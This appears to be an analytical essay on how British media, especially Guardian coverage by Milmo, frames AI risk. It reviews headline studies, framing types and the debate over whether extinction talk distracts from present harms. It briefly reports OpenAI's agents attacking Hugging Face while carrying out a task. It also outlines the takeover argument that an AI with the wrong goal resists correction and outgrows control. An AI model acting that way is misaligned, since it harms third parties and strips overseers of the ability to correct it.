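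Burnham's main proposal was the Manchester Compact, an international agreement that he hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt in November 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. It would have four "guardrails". The first is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and the third is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth, that AI should do good and stay out of the hands of bad actors, is more an aim than a rule. Byrne welcomed the list but asked whether the companies would accept it, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that people in the leading companies had told him intervention was needed.

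He would not promise a bill, telling MPs that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had set no timetable for a law of its own. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a blunter reason in a BBC interview, arguing that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. Constantin (2026) covered the interview in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* on 7 December.

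Reynolds's fear is reasonable, but it reflects the weakness that Byrne's committee wanted a law to fix. Ministers avoid legislation because they need the companies' goodwill, and they need that goodwill partly because no law gives AISI a right of access. The EU has passed an AI law, but it legislates for 27 countries, and a company would find it much easier to withdraw from Britain than from the whole EU.

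## How the reporting presents AI risk

The Milmo articles that other publications describe present AI risk mainly as a warning from a named expert, a dispute between experts, a contest between states, or a list of many risks. The choice of framing affects what readers learn, even when every fact is right.

### Warnings, disputes, contests and lists

Stories that report warnings are the easiest to find, such as Milmo's October 2023 story on the paper by Bengio, Hinton and 22 other researchers. The news in these stories is that particular people are worried. Most readers can't check the science, so they have to judge the danger largely by the speakers' reputations.

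When experts disagree about AI risk, the disagreement can become the main subject of the reporting. During the Bletchley summit, for example, Milmo reported the views of Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and objected to the focus on existential risk. Readers of that article learn that the danger is disputed, but not necessarily who has the better case.

Milmo and Courea's February 2025 report on the Paris declaration described a contest between states, focusing on who had refused to sign and why. A reader could follow the story closely and learn very little about what AI might do to them.

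Milmo's January 2025 guide to the first International AI Safety Report presents AI risks as a list. This format can cover job losses, fraud and loss of control together without relying on anyone's fame. But it can also make risks look alike when they differ enormously in likelihood and severity.

Stories often mix these framings. In Stacey and Milmo's article on the Bletchley Declaration, the warning came from governments, and the story was notable partly because China and the US had both signed. The July 2026 story about the attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit any of the four framings because it reported an event rather than a forecast.

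### Hassabis and Gomez

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites two of Milmo's articles from 2023. In one, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the world needed a body for AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. In the other, Gomez accepted that long-term existential threats need attention but argued that they might distract politicians from more immediate dangers, such as large-scale misinformation, according to Benzinga's retelling of the Guardian story, *Expert Warns AI's Current Risks More Immediate Than Doomsday Scenarios*. Fortune (2023) reported that he had told the Financial Times much the same in June.

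The disagreement between Hassabis and Gomez was narrower than it looks, and was mainly over what politicians should worry about first. Gomez did not say that extinction was impossible, and a scientific panel of the kind Hassabis wanted could also study misinformation. Readers cannot settle the matter by asking who is the real expert or who has a financial interest, because both men run companies that develop AI and Gomez co-wrote a research paper that led to today's chatbots.

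Loose vocabulary makes the dispute harder to follow, even when reporters quote it accurately. Swoboda and colleagues note that Gomez used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and contrasted them all with "immediate" and "tangible" ones. But a risk can be long-term without threatening humanity's survival, and a catastrophe could in principle come soon. They found the same looseness on the other side, in an article where Bengio seemed to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

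### What researchers found in British coverage

Several researchers have studied how the press covers AI, and most of their samples include Guardian articles. None of them examined Milmo's work separately.

In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) analysed 671 headlines about AI from UK news outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023. They sorted the headlines by recurring theme into six groups plus a remainder. The largest group, "impending danger", held 37% of the headlines. The Guardian's 97 headlines were somewhat less alarming than the average, but it also had the smallest share of positive headlines of any outlet in the study.

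| Theme of headline | Guardian | All outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impending danger | 32% | 37% |
| Explanation or information | 37% | 26% |
| Failures and misuse of AI | 14% | 11% |
| Benefits of AI | 5% | 13% |
| Experiments, humour and unclassified | 11% | 13% |

Roe and Perkins count threats other than extinction as "impending danger". One of their examples is a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. They stopped collecting on 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety announced its statement on extinction, so they missed most of the coverage that followed. They did not record who wrote the articles.

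Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, searched UK newspapers for articles that combined AI with words such as "extinction", "doomsday" and "rogue". She found 196 relevant articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release, including 30 from the Guardian and its then sister paper, the Observer. Most mentioned existential risk only in passing. She then analysed five closely and concluded that UK coverage was alarmist and relied heavily on a few men, such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton. The articles tended to quote an influential person on the danger and then change the subject, with little explanation of how the catastrophe would happen.

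The five articles Horváthová analysed are a small basis for judging a national press. The only Guardian piece among them was an opinion column by the novelist Stephen Marche, headlined "The apocalypse isn't coming", which attacked the same alarm she was criticising. The most prolific writer in her full collection worked for the Independent. Horváthová also acknowledges that she began the project because she thought the news dwelt too much on distant apocalypses.

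*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a University of Nottingham blog post, covered a longer period less formally. Nerlich searched the UK press for "existential risk" and AI and found about 200 articles, the earliest from 2007. In her account, newspapers moved from speculating about something that did not yet exist to talking urgently about regulating it. The same few people kept appearing, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees and, from 2015, Musk. She quotes several Guardian articles but doesn't name Milmo. Because she and Horváthová both searched for the language of catastrophe, neither could show how common it was in AI coverage generally.

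*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, is a much broader study. It covers online news from six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that described harm from AI, summarise each harm and assign it to one of seven categories. The model's output closely matched their own hand labels for 300 harms. The final set had 12,385 articles, including 2,114 from Britain, of which 803 came from the Guardian. Some of these are very probably Milmo's, but the study compares countries and outlets, not reporters.

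Malicious use of AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, was the most common category in the British articles, at 38%. Social, economic and environmental harm followed at 37%, and discrimination and toxic content came to 21%. The category that includes loss of control appeared in only 19% of the articles, even though it also covers ordinary technical failures. These figures suggest that the press was still covering present harms. However, they don't account for prominence, so a short item deep in a website counts as much as a front-page lead. The sample also leaves out many articles behind paywalls, which partly explains why so much of it comes from the Guardian.

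The coverage may express more excitement than dread. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) analysed 240 UK articles on generative AI from March to December 2023. She read 20 closely, then counted words in all of them. Almost 64% used language presenting the technology as revolutionary. The articles contained more positive words than negative ones, but they discussed concerns more than benefits, and the two leading concerns were misinformation and existential threat. She included only articles that mentioned generative AI in the headline or opening, so she would have missed summit stories that mentioned only frontier AI. She cites a Guardian article by Hibaq Farah and a colleague, but none by Milmo.

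ChatGPT's release in November 2022 seems to have changed who appears in these stories. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before the release with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, including the Guardian. Their software labelled sentences about AI by the kind of situation they described, such as a warning, and identified parts of that situation, such as the speaker and the topic. Coverage rose tenfold, and experts, political leaders and danger all became more prominent. The growth in warnings therefore began well before the Bletchley summit and extended far beyond the Guardian.

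In earlier research that Ryazanov and colleagues mention, Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles sampled from four British and American outlets. A reporter that prolific can differ a great deal from the press average. Ryazanov and colleagues did not collect authors' names, so none of these percentages describes Milmo.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

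Many critics argue that prominent coverage of extinction makes AI companies look powerful and responsible, lets their executives dominate the discussion, and draws attention away from people AI is already harming. The groups behind the civil society letter about Bletchley had a similar worry. The Guardian has itself published versions of this argument. Marche called talk of extinction a distraction and a form of advertising. On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit, the paper ran a report by another journalist, Johana Bhuiyan, under the headline "How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business".

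Swoboda and colleagues tried to state the argument precisely enough to test it. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate public debate on policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it allows AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at future AI.

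If it has these effects, the argument concludes, it distracts from the real harms of today.

They doubted the first effect. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2bn, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing fear of AI. Even if fear did attract money, some of that money could go towards fixing present problems. On the second effect, they noted that academics, politicians and members of civil society had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction alongside the executives. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he is not neutral, although the paper's reasoning doesn't depend on who he is.

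The reconstruction is a little too easy to refute because it requires all four effects at once, so disproving any one is enough. Most critics would probably settle for the simpler claim that ministers and editors have limited time, and that attention to extinction risk leaves less of it for biased software.

Hoes and Gilardi ran an experiment that bears on part of that simpler claim. People shown stories about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that reports the result, treats it as evidence that such stories don't distract individual readers, but leaves open whether governments and funders get distracted. In the same review, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues side with the critics and argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented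 social and environmental harms less visible.

British legislation gives the critics little support. Ministers put off a law on frontier AI while they acted against specific present-day uses of AI, which is nearly the opposite of the fourth effect. The critics may have a better case about money and expertise, since AISI focuses mostly on the most serious risks.

Gomez runs an AI company, yet he sided with the critics who say extinction talk serves such companies. So did Nick Clegg, then at Meta, who according to Swoboda and colleagues thought current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company can gain from either message, because talk of extinction makes its product sound powerful, while dismissing such talk may help it avoid strict rules on new models. The benefit to the company therefore doesn't show that either message is false.

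The events of 2026 weakened one part of the criticism. In 2023 a critic could reasonably call loss of control speculative. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a reporter could cover it as a present harm as well as a future risk. But an attack on a company is very far from human extinction, and it does not make every forecast of extinction more credible.

### The limits of balance

The opposite complaint is that balanced coverage doesn't help readers judge who is right. If a story quotes one eminent scientist who fears extinction and another who thinks the idea is silly, readers learn that experts disagree and can believe whichever one they like. Graves-Sandriman took the mixture of benefits and risks in UK coverage as a sign of quality. That mixture is better than uniform hype or panic, but two opposing quotations appear to carry equal weight even if one side has much stronger evidence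 or far more support among researchers.

The word "experts" makes this worse. Horváthová found that most of the articles she read closely grouped academics and technology executives together, and that only Marche's article really questioned the motives of people warning about extinction. Her criticism applies equally to people who play down the danger.

A reporter can help readers more by identifying exactly where people disagree. Swoboda and colleagues set out, in steps, the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from an AI system, so it may end up with the wrong goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and gains resources, so it may resist attempts to correct it. If it can also improve its own abilities, it may become too capable for anyone to stop.

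The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the argument. In an El País interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Her opponents think a system could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal. Explaining this disagreement is much clearer than saying "experts are divided", and it lets readers think about the question for themselves.

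The Hugging Face attack is evidence that AI agents may cause harm nobody asked for while carrying out a task. It is much weaker evidence about whether a far more intelligent system would share human values, which is what Mitchell and her opponents disagree about.
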